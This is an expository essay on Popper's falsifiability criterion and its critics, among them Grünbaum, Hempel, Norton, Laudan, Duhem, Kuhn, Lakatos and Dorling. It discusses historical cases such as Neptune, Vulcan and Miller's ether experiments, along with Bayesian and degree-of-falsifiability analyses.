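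The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum disputed Popper's claim that psychoanalysis is unfalsifiable in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Popper reports, he pointed out that the example of the drowning child is Popper's, not one of Freud's cases, and that Freud had described observations that would refute him. In 1895, for example, Freud wrote that phobias in people with a normal sexual life would refute his theory of anxiety neurosis. Freud also traced paranoia to repressed homosexuality, from which Grünbaum inferred that paranoia should become rarer where society stops punishing same-sex relationships. He concluded that psychoanalysis is falsifiable but that the clinical evidence does not support it, because analysts influence what their patients report.

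Grünbaum seems to be right about these claims, and Popper went too far when he wrote that no conceivable human behaviour could contradict psychoanalysis. Popper makes a better argument in a footnote, where he asks what a patient would have to do to convince an analyst that psychoanalysis was false, and whether analysts had ever agreed on this in advance. In 1915 Freud published a case of paranoia that appeared to contradict his theory, but after a second interview with the patient he decided that it fitted. The wording of the theory does not settle whether this was an honest correction or an excuse, so we have to judge that from how Freud handled the case.

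### Rules against evasion

Popper had already conceded in 1934 that logical form is not enough to make a theory empirical. A determined defender can protect any theory from refutation, for example by treating its laws as definitions. Popper reads the statement that lead melts at a certain temperature as a claim that the element with atomic number 82 always melts at that temperature, which an experiment could refute. Someone else may treat the melting point as part of what the word "lead" means. A metal that resembles lead in every other way but melts at a different temperature is then not lead, and no experiment can count against the statement. The sentence is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell by analysing it whether it is empirical.

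Popper therefore adds rules about how scientists must treat their theories. If they change a definition to escape a refutation, they have proposed a new theory and must test it afresh. If they reject a reproducible experiment, they need counter-experiments. They may not dismiss a failed prediction by claiming that somebody will one day derive the right one from the theory. Any hypothesis they add should expose the theory to more possible refutations, not merely save it from a refutation it already faces.

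By Popper's criterion, the same theory can be scientific or not, depending on how people defend it. Newton's mechanics has countless potential falsifiers, but Popper thought that anyone who defended it against Einstein on the ground that nobody had conclusively disproved it was taking the reverse of the scientific attitude. He can therefore say that Marxism began as a science and stopped being one. This dependence on how people defend a theory also makes the criterion less precise than its reputation suggests. The logical part is exact, but Popper admits that the part about method "can hardly be made quite precise", and people who apply it have to judge whether a particular excuse is reasonable.

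### Hempel's objection from logic

In 1950 the logician Carl Hempel pointed out that simple logical steps can lead from a falsifiable statement to an unfalsifiable one. Norton gives two examples of his own, the first about electrons. Physicists hold that every electron has a property called spin with the value one half. "All electrons have spin one half" is falsifiable, since one exception would refute it. Its negation, "there is an electron that does not have spin one half", is unfalsifiable, since nobody can check every electron.

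The other example is Mercury's orbit, which departs slightly from what Newton's theory predicts. Nineteenth-century astronomers suggested that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was disturbing it. Norton considers the claim that Vulcan, with a suitable mass and orbit, allows Newton's theory to account for Mercury's motion. Observers refuted this claim when they found no planet in the predicted place. But it entails the weaker claim that there is some way for Newton's theory to account for Mercury's motion, which no observation can refute, because there may be a way that nobody has thought of. Norton complains that on Popper's criterion a physicist who merely wonders whether a law has exceptions has stopped doing science.

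Popper answered the first example by distinguishing testability from meaning. Hempel's point would be fatal to a test of meaning, because the negation of a meaningful sentence has to be meaningful. But the negation of a testable sentence need not be testable, as Popper had said in 1934. The example about Vulcan is no more damaging. Every theory entails truths of logic, which nobody regards as empirical, so any reasonable criterion must allow an empirical statement to entail one that is not. The physicist who wonders about exceptions has done nothing wrong either, because Popper attaches no blame to metaphysical statements. It would help to call such a statement "not testable by itself" rather than "unscientific".

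A related difficulty, harder to dismiss, is that a falsifiable theory may contain claims that no observation bears on. "Newton's laws are true, and the universe has a purpose" is falsifiable because it contradicts every observation that Newton's laws contradict. Popper concedes that no fixed rule removes such untestable claims. Scientists can drop the untestable part of a theory only if someone manages to separate it from the testable part. The criterion therefore applies best to whole theories rather than to their individual claims.

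### Whether the criterion is too permissive or too strict

Norton also objects that the criterion admits far too much. Psychics who offer to help the police find a murderer make predictions that can fail, and commonly do. Norton (2025), in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, adds the flat-earth theories of the nineteenth century, which depicted the earth as a disc with the North Pole at its centre. On such a disc, lines of longitude keep spreading apart south of the equator, so the tips of Africa and South America must be much farther apart than on a globe, which any sailor could check. Dowsers, who claim to find underground water with a stick, also make testable claims, and in 1986 a German ministry paid for a trial with 500 of them.

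A defender of Popper can say that he did not mean "empirical" as praise. A theory that scientists have tested and refuted is still empirical, but it is false and should be discarded. Dowsers who explain away every failure, or who appeal to clairvoyance once physics has ruled out dowsing, break Popper's rules in the same way as the Marxists he criticized.

Norton would answer that falsifiability puts the flat-earth theory in the same class as Newton's physics, since both are falsifiable and false. He thinks the important difference is that Newton's theory agreed with the evidence available when Newton proposed it, whereas the flat-earthers contradicted centuries of astronomy and surveying. Popper can also distinguish the two, because Newton's theory had survived severe tests, but he would then be relying on the record of testing rather than on falsifiability. Someone deciding whether to rely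 on a prediction learns little from knowing that the theory behind it could be refuted.

In Norton's contrasting example, archaeologists completely excavate and catalogue a site before builders level it. They infer from charred bones what the inhabitants ate. They can make no new predictions because all possible evidence has already been collected, so Norton concludes that the criterion would wrongly exclude their theory.

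This seems to misapply the definition. A potential falsifier only has to be possible. If the archaeologists hold that the inhabitants never cooked fish, the statement that a charred fish bone lay in a certain hearth contradicts their theory, whether or not anybody can still dig there. Popper discusses a similar case, in which someone reports a family of white ravens in the New York zoo and a visitor who comes to check hears that the birds have died. The visitor can still question witnesses and look at documents, and archaeologists can go back to the catalogue. Norton's example does raise a different problem, because Popper counts evidence in favour of a theory only if it comes from a genuine attempt to refute the theory. Archaeologists who built theirs from the complete evidence may never have made such an attempt.

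Norton has a better example from cosmology. Cosmologists assume that the universe is roughly uniform on a large enough scale. If space is infinite, they can respond to any irregularity by moving to a larger scale, so no observation refutes the assumption. Popper's remark about hafnium suggests the reply that the assumption should be judged as part of a theory. Cosmologists use it to derive models of the universe, and observations can contradict those models. But if the scale is left unspecified, they can always blame a failure on something other than the assumption, and the question of evasion returns.

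### The dispute over evolution

In his autobiography, *Unended Quest* (1976), Popper applied the criterion to Darwinism and called it a "metaphysical research programme" rather than a testable theory. He was objecting to natural selection. If biologists measure fitness by survival, then "the fittest survive" comes close to saying that the survivors survive, which no observation could contradict. He still called the theory invaluable and said it helped biologists understand how bacteria adapt to penicillin.

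He withdrew this judgement in a lecture at Darwin College, Cambridge, in 1977. He now held that biologists can state the theory of natural selection so that it is far from a tautology. In its strict form, the theory claims that natural selection alone explains every feature of every organism. This claim is testable, and Popper thought it false. The peacock's tail, for example, is better explained by the preferences of peahens, which Darwin had treated separately as sexual selection.

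Norton says that opponents of evolution nonetheless used the criterion to call the theory unscientific, pointing to the small role of prediction in evolutionary biology. The word "prediction" does occur only seven times in *On the Origin of Species*, and after the argument from pigeon breeding Darwin mostly shows that his theory is the best explanation of facts naturalists already knew. But a theory can have potential falsifiers even if its supporters make few predictions. For example, a rabbit skeleton in rock hundreds of millions of years older than the first mammals would contradict the accepted history of life. Popper's doubts had concerned natural selection, so they gave no support to people who denied that species share ancestors.

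Scientists, in turn, used the criterion against creationism. In 1982 Judge William Overton struck down an Arkansas law that required schools to give equal time to "creation science", partly because he found that creation science was not testable or falsifiable. The philosopher of science Larry Laudan disagreed with this reasoning. The Panda's Thumb's *Laudan, demarcation and the vacuity of Intelligent design* (2006) reports that Laudan argued that creation science is testable, tentative and falsifiable, and that advocates of intelligent design have often quoted him since. Laudan did not support their cause. He argued that scientists had tested creationist claims, such as the claim that the earth is only thousands of years old, and found them false.

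The same exchange took place again from 1999, when the US National Academy of Sciences declared that creation science "cannot be meaningfully tested". Supporters of intelligent design replied in 2005 that a realistic Darwinian path from a simple ancestor to the rotating tail of a bacterium would refute their view. In 2008 the Academy described such a path, and Norton observes that in doing so it treated the view as falsifiable. In the same publication it prominently featured *Tiktaalik*, a fossil intermediate between fish and four-legged animals, and presented its discovery as a successful prediction. Norton thinks the Academy distorted its own case to satisfy Popper's criterion. Most of the evidence it listed consists of fossils, DNA comparisons and the distribution of species, from which biologists infer past events.

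Both sides were partly right about creationism, because it combines claims of different kinds. The claim that the earth is a few thousand years old is falsifiable and false, but the claim that a designer of unspecified powers and purposes made living things is compatible with any fossil. The criterion gives a sensible answer for each claim and causes problems only when a court or an academy wants one verdict on the whole movement.

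### Laudan and the later defences of demarcation

Laudan (1983), in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, extended his complaint to every attempt to find a single criterion. A criterion has to state a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for being a science, because it needs a necessary condition to exclude astrology and a sufficient one to establish that physics is a science. Laudan doubted that any condition could do both, because the activities that people call sciences differ too much in their methods and in how well their results are supported. He thought falsifiability was an especially bad criterion because it counts a crank's claims as scientific if they can be shown to be false. He advised philosophers to drop the word "pseudoscience" and to ask what evidence there is for each particular claim.

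Work on the demarcation problem declined after Laudan's paper and later revived, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science*. Massimo Pigliucci and Martin Mahner replied in 2013 that a concept can be useful without necessary and sufficient conditions. Sciences may resemble one another in overlapping ways, as family members do, without all sharing any one feature. Sven Ove Hansson argued the same year that a definition is possible, but that each discipline must add its own criteria before anyone can apply it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* describes another approach, which asks whether the people making the claims care if what they say is true.

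Other replies question what Laudan demanded of a criterion. A Polish article, *Laudan vs. Lakatos*, argues that a good criterion should allow one theory to be more scientific than another. It finds such a criterion in the work of Popper's colleague Imre Lakatos, whom Laudan's paper had passed over. Lakatos compared whole research programmes by how much progress they made. *Pluralism and the Problems of Demarcation* accepts that no single criterion will do, and argues that there are several demarcation questions with different answers. A school board deciding what to teach, for instance, need not use the same standard as a funding agency willing to fund speculative ideas.

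These replies weaken Laudan's conclusion more than they help Popper, since none of them makes falsifiability sufficient on its own. Norton, who wants to judge theories by their inductive support, still treats unfalsifiability as a warning sign. If nothing could count against a claim, it may concern something no evidence can reach, such as a universe that never interacts with ours, or its supporters may have been making excuses for it. But this sign can mislead, as it would have with atomism, which had no testable consequences for most of its history because atoms were supposed to be far too small to detect. Norton thinks it would have been a mistake to class atomism with the spirits of the Victorian séance. He and Popper largely agree here, since Popper also regarded early atomism as untestable but worthwhile speculation.

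## What a failed prediction refutes

A single black swan refutes the law that all swans are white, but few scientific laws are so easy to test. Newton's law of gravitation alone does not imply where Uranus will be tonight. To work that out, an astronomer also needs the masses of the sun and planets, their positions at some earlier date, the assumption that no other body pulls noticeably on Uranus, and a theory of how the atmosphere and the telescope bend light. If Uranus is not where the astronomer predicted, the error may be in Newton's law or in any of these other premises.

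### Duhem's problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained this difficulty in 1906, some thirty years before Popper's work, as Worrall points out. The further assumptions that a prediction needs are auxiliary hypotheses. Let T be the theory, A all the auxiliary hypotheses taken together, and O the prediction:

T and A together entail O.
O is false.
Therefore T and A are not both true.

The conclusion allows for T to be true and A false. If A consists of five assumptions, the error could lie in T or any of the five, and more than one of them may be false. *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (Mayo 1996) quotes Duhem's conclusion that a physicist who blames one hypothesis implicitly trusts all the others, so the verdict deserves no more confidence than they do.

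Popper accepted that, by modus tollens, a failed prediction falsifies the whole system used to derive it, not any single statement in that system. He thought scientists could narrow the search in two cases. If the prediction does not depend on some part of the system, that part is not involved in the falsification. And if a new, more general hypothesis explains a well-tested law but one of its new consequences fails, physicists may attribute the failure to the hypothesis and keep the law. Otherwise, he thought, scientists often have only "scientific instinct", helped by further tests, to tell them what to change. He added that instinct can mislead, because great advances have come from changing an assumption that everyone thought harmless. Einstein, for example, gave up the assumption that two events simultaneous for one observer are simultaneous for all.

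The problem also affects Popper's definition of falsifiability, which requires a basic statement that contradicts the theory. "Uranus was at this position last year" is a basic statement, but "No unknown body disturbs Uranus" is not, because it denies that a certain kind of thing exists, as a law of nature does. Newton's theory conflicts with a strange orbit only if the astronomer also assumes that no unknown body is disturbing the planet. In cases like this, the theory is falsifiable only together with an assumption that nobody can establish by observation.

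### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from its calculated path by more than observational error could explain. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. Each calculated where an unseen planet must be to pull Uranus off course. In September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin observatory, pointed a telescope at the place Le Verrier gave him and found Neptune within one degree of it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper used this as his example of a legitimate way to save a theory.

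Mercury's orbit posed the same kind of difficulty. Its nearest point to the sun moves slowly round the sun, and the pull of the other planets explains most but not all of this movement. By modern figures, about 43 seconds of arc per century remain unexplained (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree). In 1859 Le Verrier reported the discrepancy and attributed it to an unseen planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit. A few observers thought they had seen it, but nobody could confirm the sightings. Astronomers searched near the sun during total eclipses, when the moon blocks the glare, and found no planet.

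Astronomers did not abandon Newton's theory because of the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Some suggested that a ring of dust near the sun caused it, and others proposed a tiny change in the law by which gravity weakens with distance. The discrepancy remained until November 1915, when Einstein deduced the missing 43 arcseconds per century from general relativity without assuming any extra matter.

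Le Verrier twice made the same change to the same theory, adding an unseen planet, and was right once. In 1859, there was no logical difference between the two cases. If anything, his success with Neptune was a reason to expect Vulcan, though only for people who accept inductive reasons. Both proposals were respectable because observers could check a particular part of the sky for each planet and find it missing.

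### Popper's rules for accepting a refutation

Popper answers Duhem with a set of rules for scientists. The first group concerns the report that the prediction failed. Popper compares accepting such a report to reaching a jury's verdict. A jury answers a precise question of fact, which depends on the law under which the defendant is on trial. The judge then deduces a judgment from the verdict and the law. Anyone can check that deduction, but they can challenge the verdict only by asking whether the jury followed the proper procedure. A verdict is not true merely because the jury reached it, so a court may later quash it. Similarly, astronomers record the position of Uranus to answer a question that arises from a theory, and they can reopen the matter if the record looks doubtful.

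Scientists could go on checking a report forever, because each check depends on reports that someone else could check. Popper compares science to a building on piles driven into a swamp. The builders stop when the piles are firm enough to carry the structure for the time being, although they have not reached rock. He admits that this brings him close to the conventionalists, who held that scientists adopt the laws of nature by agreement and choose the simplest. But Popper lets scientists decide only about singular statements, and once they accept a report, they may have to give up a law they like.

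Popper requires the effect to be reproducible, so scientists must propose what he calls a falsifying hypothesis, a modest general statement that describes the effect and tells others how to find it. This hypothesis must also pass tests of its own. The discrepancies in the orbits of Uranus and Mercury easily met these requirements.

If scientists keep the theory and change an auxiliary hypothesis instead, Popper requires the change to raise testability. A change that saves the theory but adds no new testable consequence is ad hoc. Popper's example of a good addition is Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle, under which no two electrons in an atom can be in the same state. His example of a bad one was the contraction hypothesis. After physicists failed to detect the ether wind, George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that moving bodies shrink along their direction of motion by just enough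 to hide it. Popper wrote in 1934 that this hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences. Grünbaum showed in 1959 that it had some, and Popper conceded the mistake in a footnote. He still thought the hypothesis was less testable than special relativity, and concluded that a change can be more or less ad hoc.

These rules exclude excuses, but they seldom identify which assumption is false. In 1859 they allowed astronomers to propose Vulcan, and they would equally have allowed dust or a new law of gravity, as long as each came with a prediction. Popper could reply that scientists should test all three, which is good advice for astronomers who can wait but of little use to anyone who needs an answer before the searches are over.

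### Miller's ether wind

The dispute over Dayton Miller's experiments shows how physicists behave while they wait. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the ether wind in Cleveland. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along two paths at right angles and reunited them, which produced bright and dark bands called fringes. A wind that delayed the light more on one path than on the other would shift the fringes as the apparatus turned, but they found no shift of the expected size. Miller suspected that the earth drags the ether along near its surface and that thick walls keep the wind out. So he set up an apparatus in a lightly constructed building on Mount Wilson in California, at 1,740 metres, and in 1925 he announced a wind of about ten kilometres per second.

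Einstein conceded that Miller's result, if it held up, would refute relativity, including general relativity in its then-current form. In the letters between Slosson and Einstein (1925), he told the journalist Edwin Slosson that experiment was "the supreme judge". But in *To Paul Ehrenfest*, a letter to a fellow physicist, Einstein (1925) privately confessed to a low opinion of the experiment "at the bottom of my black soul". He attributed this less to blind trust in relativity than to his conviction that the difference between Cleveland and Mount Wilson could not matter much.

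In another letter that September, Einstein (1925) proposed a cause for Miller's result. If the air on one path was about a tenth of a degree warmer than on the other, the fringes would shift as much as Miller had observed. Sunlight on the walls could warm the air unevenly, and fans would remove the difference. Einstein had written to ask Miller about this. In January 1926, in *My Theory and Miller's Experiments*, Einstein (1926) publicly advised betting against Miller and said he would gladly put his own money on it. His reasons were that Miller's results were irregular and implied that the speed of light depended heavily on altitude, and that a German physicist, Rudolf Tomaschek, had found no ether wind in an electrical experiment high above sea level.

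Physicists disagreed about Miller's observations. The Einstein Papers' *Introduction to Volume 15* reports that the physicist Wilhelm Wien thought relativity was finished if the observations stood, and that he could hardly doubt them any more. The astronomer Arthur Eddington pointed out that the earth's motion shifts the apparent positions of stars, and that observatories on mountains measured the same shift as those at sea level. Roy Kennedy, a young physicist in California, then repeated the experiment with an apparatus four to five times as sensitive as Miller's and found no ether wind, according to the Einstein Papers. Michelson found none on Mount Wilson either, and in 1930 Georg Joos reported from Jena that any ether wind was slower than 1.5 kilometres per second.

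Popper's rules fit much of this. Miller's effect was not reproducible, so it did not falsify relativity. Einstein's appeal to warm air was not ad hoc, because anyone could test it by controlling the temperature. But Einstein was willing to bet before Kennedy had a result, and Popper's rules give no way to set odds. Einstein based his odds on what he already knew about altitude, irregular data and Tomaschek's experiment. That is hard to describe as anything but a judgement of probability.

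Physicists also rejected the result long before anyone could say exactly what had gone wrong. In 2006, Roberts reanalysed the original data in *An Explanation of Dayton Miller's Anomalous "Ether Drift" Result*. In one run of twenty turns, the fringes drifted by about six fringe widths, roughly a hundred times the signal Miller extracted. Miller assumed that the drift during each turn was steady, subtracted it, and averaged the turns. Roberts shows that this procedure makes almost any slow, uneven drift look like a wave that repeats every half turn, which is the pattern a real ether wind would have produced. With proper margins of error, the signal disappears. Roberts thinks that until then people had accepted or rejected Miller's result mainly out of prejudice. This seems unfair to the physicists who repeated the experiment, since a failure to reproduce an effect is a good reason to doubt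 it even if nobody can yet explain the original reading.

### Kuhn's objection and Lakatos's repair

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn denied that scientists normally test their fundamental theories. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that they mostly do what he called normal science, in which they take a paradigm (a shared body of theory and model solutions) for granted and treat a failed prediction as a puzzle to solve within it. For sixty years, for example, Newton's theory seemed to yield only half the observed motion of the point where the moon comes closest to the earth. Physicists kept the theory, and in 1750 Alexis Clairaut found that the error was in the mathematics. Kuhn remarked that if every mismatch with observation were a reason to reject a theory, scientists would have to reject all theories at all times. In his view, a crisis begins only when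 important puzzles go unsolved for long enough, and scientists abandon the old paradigm only when they have another to adopt.

Kuhn denied that rules settle the choice between paradigms. As Mayo explains, he agreed that scientists look for accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, but thought they interpret these standards differently and give them different weights. One theory may be more accurate and its rival more consistent with the rest of physics. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), Lakatos complained that this turned scientific change into a kind of religious conversion. He hoped to save a more sophisticated falsificationism, but he accepted Kuhn's criticism of what both called naive falsificationism, the view that scientists must drop a theory once a test goes against it.

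Lakatos uses an imaginary case to show how little a single failed prediction refutes. A Newtonian astronomer finds a planet off course and proposes that an unseen planet is the cause. When nobody finds it, he says that it is too small for existing telescopes and asks for a bigger one. When that fails too, he proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the planet, and then that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite sent to look for the dust. Each proposal can be tested and fails its test, but none of these failures forces anyone to give up Newton's theory.

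Lakatos concluded that we should judge a series of theories, which he called a research programme. It has a hard core, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, that its supporters agree not to blame for failed predictions, and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they change instead. A programme is theoretically progressive if each change predicts some new fact, and empirically progressive if observations also confirm some of these predictions. It is degenerating if the changes only accommodate known facts. A theory counts as falsified only when a better theory explains its successes and also predicts new facts, some of them confirmed.

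By this test, the Neptune hypothesis was progress of both kinds, while the Vulcan hypothesis was progress only in theory, because its new prediction failed. Astronomers were still not foolish to keep Newton's theory after the search for Vulcan, because they had no better one until Einstein's, which accounted for Mercury's orbit and also predicted the bending of starlight.

It is much less clear that anyone can use the test to decide what to do now. A programme may degenerate for decades and then recover. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout proposed that the atoms of every element weigh a whole number of times as much as a hydrogen atom. Chlorine, at about 35.5, did not fit, and better measurements strengthened the case against him. But early in the twentieth century, chemists discovered that chlorine is a mixture of atoms weighing about 35 and 37. Lakatos used this case himself and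 admitted that it can be rational to stay with a degenerating programme in the hope that it will recover. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend replied that such a standard has no practical force without a time limit, and that whatever the limit, one can ask why not wait a little longer.

Feyerabend seems to be right about this. Lakatos's test compares the records of two programmes up to today, which is useful to a historian, and perhaps to a student who wants to join the more progressive one. To judge from those records which programme will predict better next year, we would have to assume that progressive programmes tend to keep progressing. Lakatos gives no argument for that assumption in his definition of progress, and Prout's case is a reason not to rely on it without exception.

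### Dorling's calculation

Some Bayesians think they can do better, because they can calculate how far a failed prediction should lower the probability of each hypothesis involved, rather than having to choose between keeping a theory and rejecting it. Jon Dorling published the standard example in 1979. He goes through it again in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982) and corrects some of his first impressions.

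The moon, for example, seems to move slightly faster from century to century. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounts for this, and astronomers celebrated the result as a triumph. In 1853 Adams, one of the two men who had predicted Neptune, found an error in the calculation. The theory explained only about half the effect, so the same observations now contradicted the prediction. Astronomers hardly doubted Newton's theory and instead gave up the auxiliary hypothesis that tidal friction, and anything else that might alter the earth's rotation, is too weak to matter. Tides slow the earth's rotation and make the days longer, so an astronomer who measures time in days sees the moon speed up.

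Let T be the relevant part of Newton's theory, A the hypothesis that tidal friction and similar influences are negligible, and E the observed acceleration. Dorling gives T a prior probability of 0.9 and A a prior of 0.6, and treats the two as independent, so that the prior of "T and A" is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. He then needs four likelihoods, which are the probabilities of E on each combination of hypotheses. If T and A are both true, E is impossible. If A is false, he sets the probability of E at 1/20, or 0.05, whether or not T is true. If A is true and T is false, he sets it fifty times lower, at 0.001. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood, and dividing by the sum of the products, gives the posteriors:

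| Combination | Prior | Probability of E | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T and A | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T and not-A | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.897 |
| not-T and A | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |
| not-T and not-A | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.100 |
| Sum | 1 | | 0.02006 | 1 |

The posterior of T is the sum of the two rows in which T is true, and likewise for A:

P(T|E) = 0 + 0.018/0.02006 = 0.897
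P(A|E) = 0 + 0.00006/0.02006 = 0.003

Dorling is therefore correct that the failed prediction lowers the probability of the theory, T, from 0.9 to 0.897 and that of the auxiliary, A, from 0.6 to 0.003. T and A cannot both be true once E has happened, so their posteriors cannot add up to more than 1. If T stays at about 0.9, A must therefore fall to about 0.1 or lower. The rest of A's fall comes from the likelihoods.

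### Where the likelihoods come from

The 1/20 is the chance that an unknown disturbance would produce an effect in the right direction and within 10 per cent of the observed size. Dorling found that its value makes no difference to the result. It is a factor in every nonzero likelihood, including 0.001 (1/20 × 1/50), so it cancels when we divide by the sum.

The figure of 1/50 matters a great deal. It is the share of an astronomer's belief in Newton's rivals that, at the time, would have gone to those able to explain the acceleration without tidal friction. Dorling has a physical reason for making it small. Most of the rival theories have equations that work equally well forwards and backwards in time, and these produce no lasting acceleration. Theories in which gravity takes time to travel usually produce far too much. Even so, 1/50 is his estimate of what a typical astronomer would have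 thought, including about theories nobody had yet proposed.

The priors matter less than one might expect. If we exchange them, giving T 0.6 and A 0.9, T falls only to 0.56 while A falls to 0.067. The failed prediction still counts mostly against A, even though A started out more probable. But if every rival explained the acceleration as well as tidal friction does, so that 1/50 became 1, the same exchanged priors would leave T at 0.13 and A at 0.78. Dorling concludes that how well the alternatives explain a result usually decides which hypothesis it counts against. He thinks this is why failed predictions damaged Marxism more than Newtonian physics. Marx expected workers' living standards to fall under capitalism, and most rival theories could easily explain their rise.

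This gives a reason for Lakatos's claim that a theory is refuted only when there is a better one to replace it. When the search for Vulcan failed, no established rival explained Mercury's motion, so the failure did little to discredit Newton's theory. General relativity later did explain it. But a Bayesian astronomer in 1859 should already have assigned some probability to theories like Einstein's and estimated how well they would explain Mercury's motion. Wesley Salmon, whom Mayo quotes, called that kind of question "utterly intractable", because the answer depends on the future history of science.

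Dorling also describes a failed prediction that supported the theory being tested. Einstein and Wander de Haas tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny electric currents circulating inside matter, and the result differed from the prediction by a factor of two. Physicists could find no mistake in the simple calculation and no disturbance that could explain the discrepancy. They still took the experiment as strong support, because without such currents a result even that close would have been extremely unlikely. Relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the missing factor. On a strict reading of modus tollens, the experiment only refuted the theory together with its auxiliaries.

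Mayo, a philosopher who works on statistical testing, does not think Dorling has solved Duhem's problem. She calls his calculation a homework exercise in finding numbers that yield the verdict scientists had already reached. She points out that scientists who held the same degrees of belief with T and A exchanged would blame the theory instead. They would have to exchange the likelihoods as well as the priors, however, and Dorling gave a physical argument for his likelihoods. Her more serious complaint is that the calculation does not help anyone find out whether tidal friction is strong enough. Other astronomers would ask anyone who blamed the tides for evidence about them, and a degree of belief would not be enough.

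Mayo argues that scientists should test the auxiliary hypothesis separately. One set of photographs from the 1919 eclipse disagreed with Einstein's prediction, and Eddington blamed a distorted mirror. His well-known support for Einstein made his opponents more suspicious, but the argument depended on a detailed analysis of the photographs, which both sides could check. Scientists often know their instruments better than the subject they are investigating, so they can settle whether a mirror was distorted without first agreeing about gravity.

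When such a test is possible, it is better than an estimate of what scientists would have believed. Kennedy's repetition settled more about Miller's result than Einstein's willingness to bet did. But the test may take years, and someone may need the prediction sooner. An astronomer forecasting eclipses in the 1850s had to decide at once whether to correct for the tides. For that decision, an estimate like Dorling's 1/50, supported by a physical argument, was better than no estimate.

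## Degrees of falsifiability

Popper lets scientists rescue a theory only by a change that makes it more testable, so he needs a way to compare the testability of two theories. He does so by comparing the possible observations they rule out. He defines a theory's empirical content as the class of these potential falsifiers. The more of them a theory has, the more information it gives about the world.

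Popper counts one theory as more falsifiable than another if it forbids everything the other forbids and something more. When neither theory forbids everything the other does, he compares how many observations it takes to refute each. He cannot compare theories by counting their potential falsifiers, because every falsifiable theory has infinitely many. For example, "There is a black swan on this lake" contradicts the law that all swans are white, and so does the same statement joined to any other, such as "and it is raining in Vienna".

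### Universality and precision

Popper illustrates the comparison with four possible laws about bodies that move in closed orbits:

- All heavenly bodies move in circles.
- All planets move in circles.
- All heavenly bodies move in ellipses.
- All planets move in ellipses.

The law that all heavenly bodies move in circles entails that all planets move in circles. It also entails that all heavenly bodies, and therefore all planets, move in ellipses, because a circle is an ellipse whose axes are equal. A planet on an elongated ellipse would contradict both laws about circles, but a comet on such an orbit would contradict only the first. The first law is more falsifiable because it is more universal, so it forbids everything the second forbids and more.

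A law can also gain content by being more precise. "All planets move in circles" and "all planets move in ellipses" cover the same bodies, and both forbid orbits that are not ellipses, but the first also forbids every elongated ellipse.

Some pairs of laws cannot be ranked in this way because each forbids something the other allows. A planet on an elongated ellipse contradicts "all planets move in circles" but not "all heavenly bodies move in ellipses", while a comet on an egg-shaped orbit contradicts only the second law.

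Popper's rule is to prefer the theories that scientists can test most severely. He thinks this explains why physicists try to deduce their laws from more universal ones, and why they keep improving their instruments. If the predictions of two theories differ by less than the instruments can detect, no experiment can decide between them. High content is not evidence of truth under this rule, since a theory can forbid a great deal and still be false, as "All heavenly bodies move in squares" does.

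### Content and logical probability

A theory that forbids more is less probable before anyone looks at the evidence. For example, when a fair die is rolled, "It will land on an even number" forbids three of the six results and has a probability of 1/2, while "It will land on six" forbids five and has a probability of 1/6.

No theory can be more probable than a statement it entails. Every circle is an ellipse, so "all planets move in circles" cannot be more probable than "all planets move in ellipses". Popper uses "logical probability" for the probability a statement has by virtue of its form alone. It falls as the statement's content rises, from 1 for a truth of logic to 0 for a contradiction, with empirical theories in between.

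Popper did not think there was a natural way to give every theory a number on this scale. He remarked that comparing "all adult men are more than two feet high" with "all adult men are less than nine feet high" requires choosing a measure of heights, and logic does not supply one.

He uses fortune-tellers to show why high probability is a poor aim. Palmists usually make such vague predictions that they can hardly be wrong, and nobody thinks more of palmistry when the predictions come true. Someone who wanted only probable statements would do best to say nothing that could be false. (Popper also used this as an argument against Bayesian confirmation.)

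### The dimension of a theory

Popper introduces the dimension of a theory to compare claims that the methods described so far cannot, such as the claim that a planet moves in a circle and the claim that a comet moves in a parabola. Neither claim entails the other, even if both are about the same body, because no circle is a parabola. A theory has dimension d if no set of d observations can contradict it but some set of d + 1 observations can.

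One has to fix what counts as a single observation, since any report can be split into smaller ones. For orbits, Popper counts each position of the body as one. The equation of a circle is

(x − a)² + (y − b)² = r²

The numbers a and b give the centre and r gives the radius. The theory that the orbit is a circle leaves all three open, so they are its parameters, which observers may adjust to fit what they see. Three positions fix them. If an astronomer sees the body at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the circle must have its centre at (0, 0) and a radius of 1. A fourth position at (0, −1) agrees with this circle, but one at (0, −2) refutes the theory. The theory's dimension is therefore three.

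An ellipse has five parameters: two for the centre, two for the lengths of the axes and one for the tilt. Popper therefore gives the ellipse theory dimension five, and refuting it takes six positions. The four positions that refuted the circle all lie on an ellipse centred at (0, −0.5), so they do not refute the ellipse theory. By the same count, a straight line has dimension two and a parabola four.

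Popper believes that starting with an easily refuted theory helped the astronomer Johannes Kepler discover that planets move in ellipses. Kepler began with circles and found that they did not fit. Popper calls this negative result Kepler's first real success, and doubts that Kepler would have got anywhere if he had started with a theory harder to refute.

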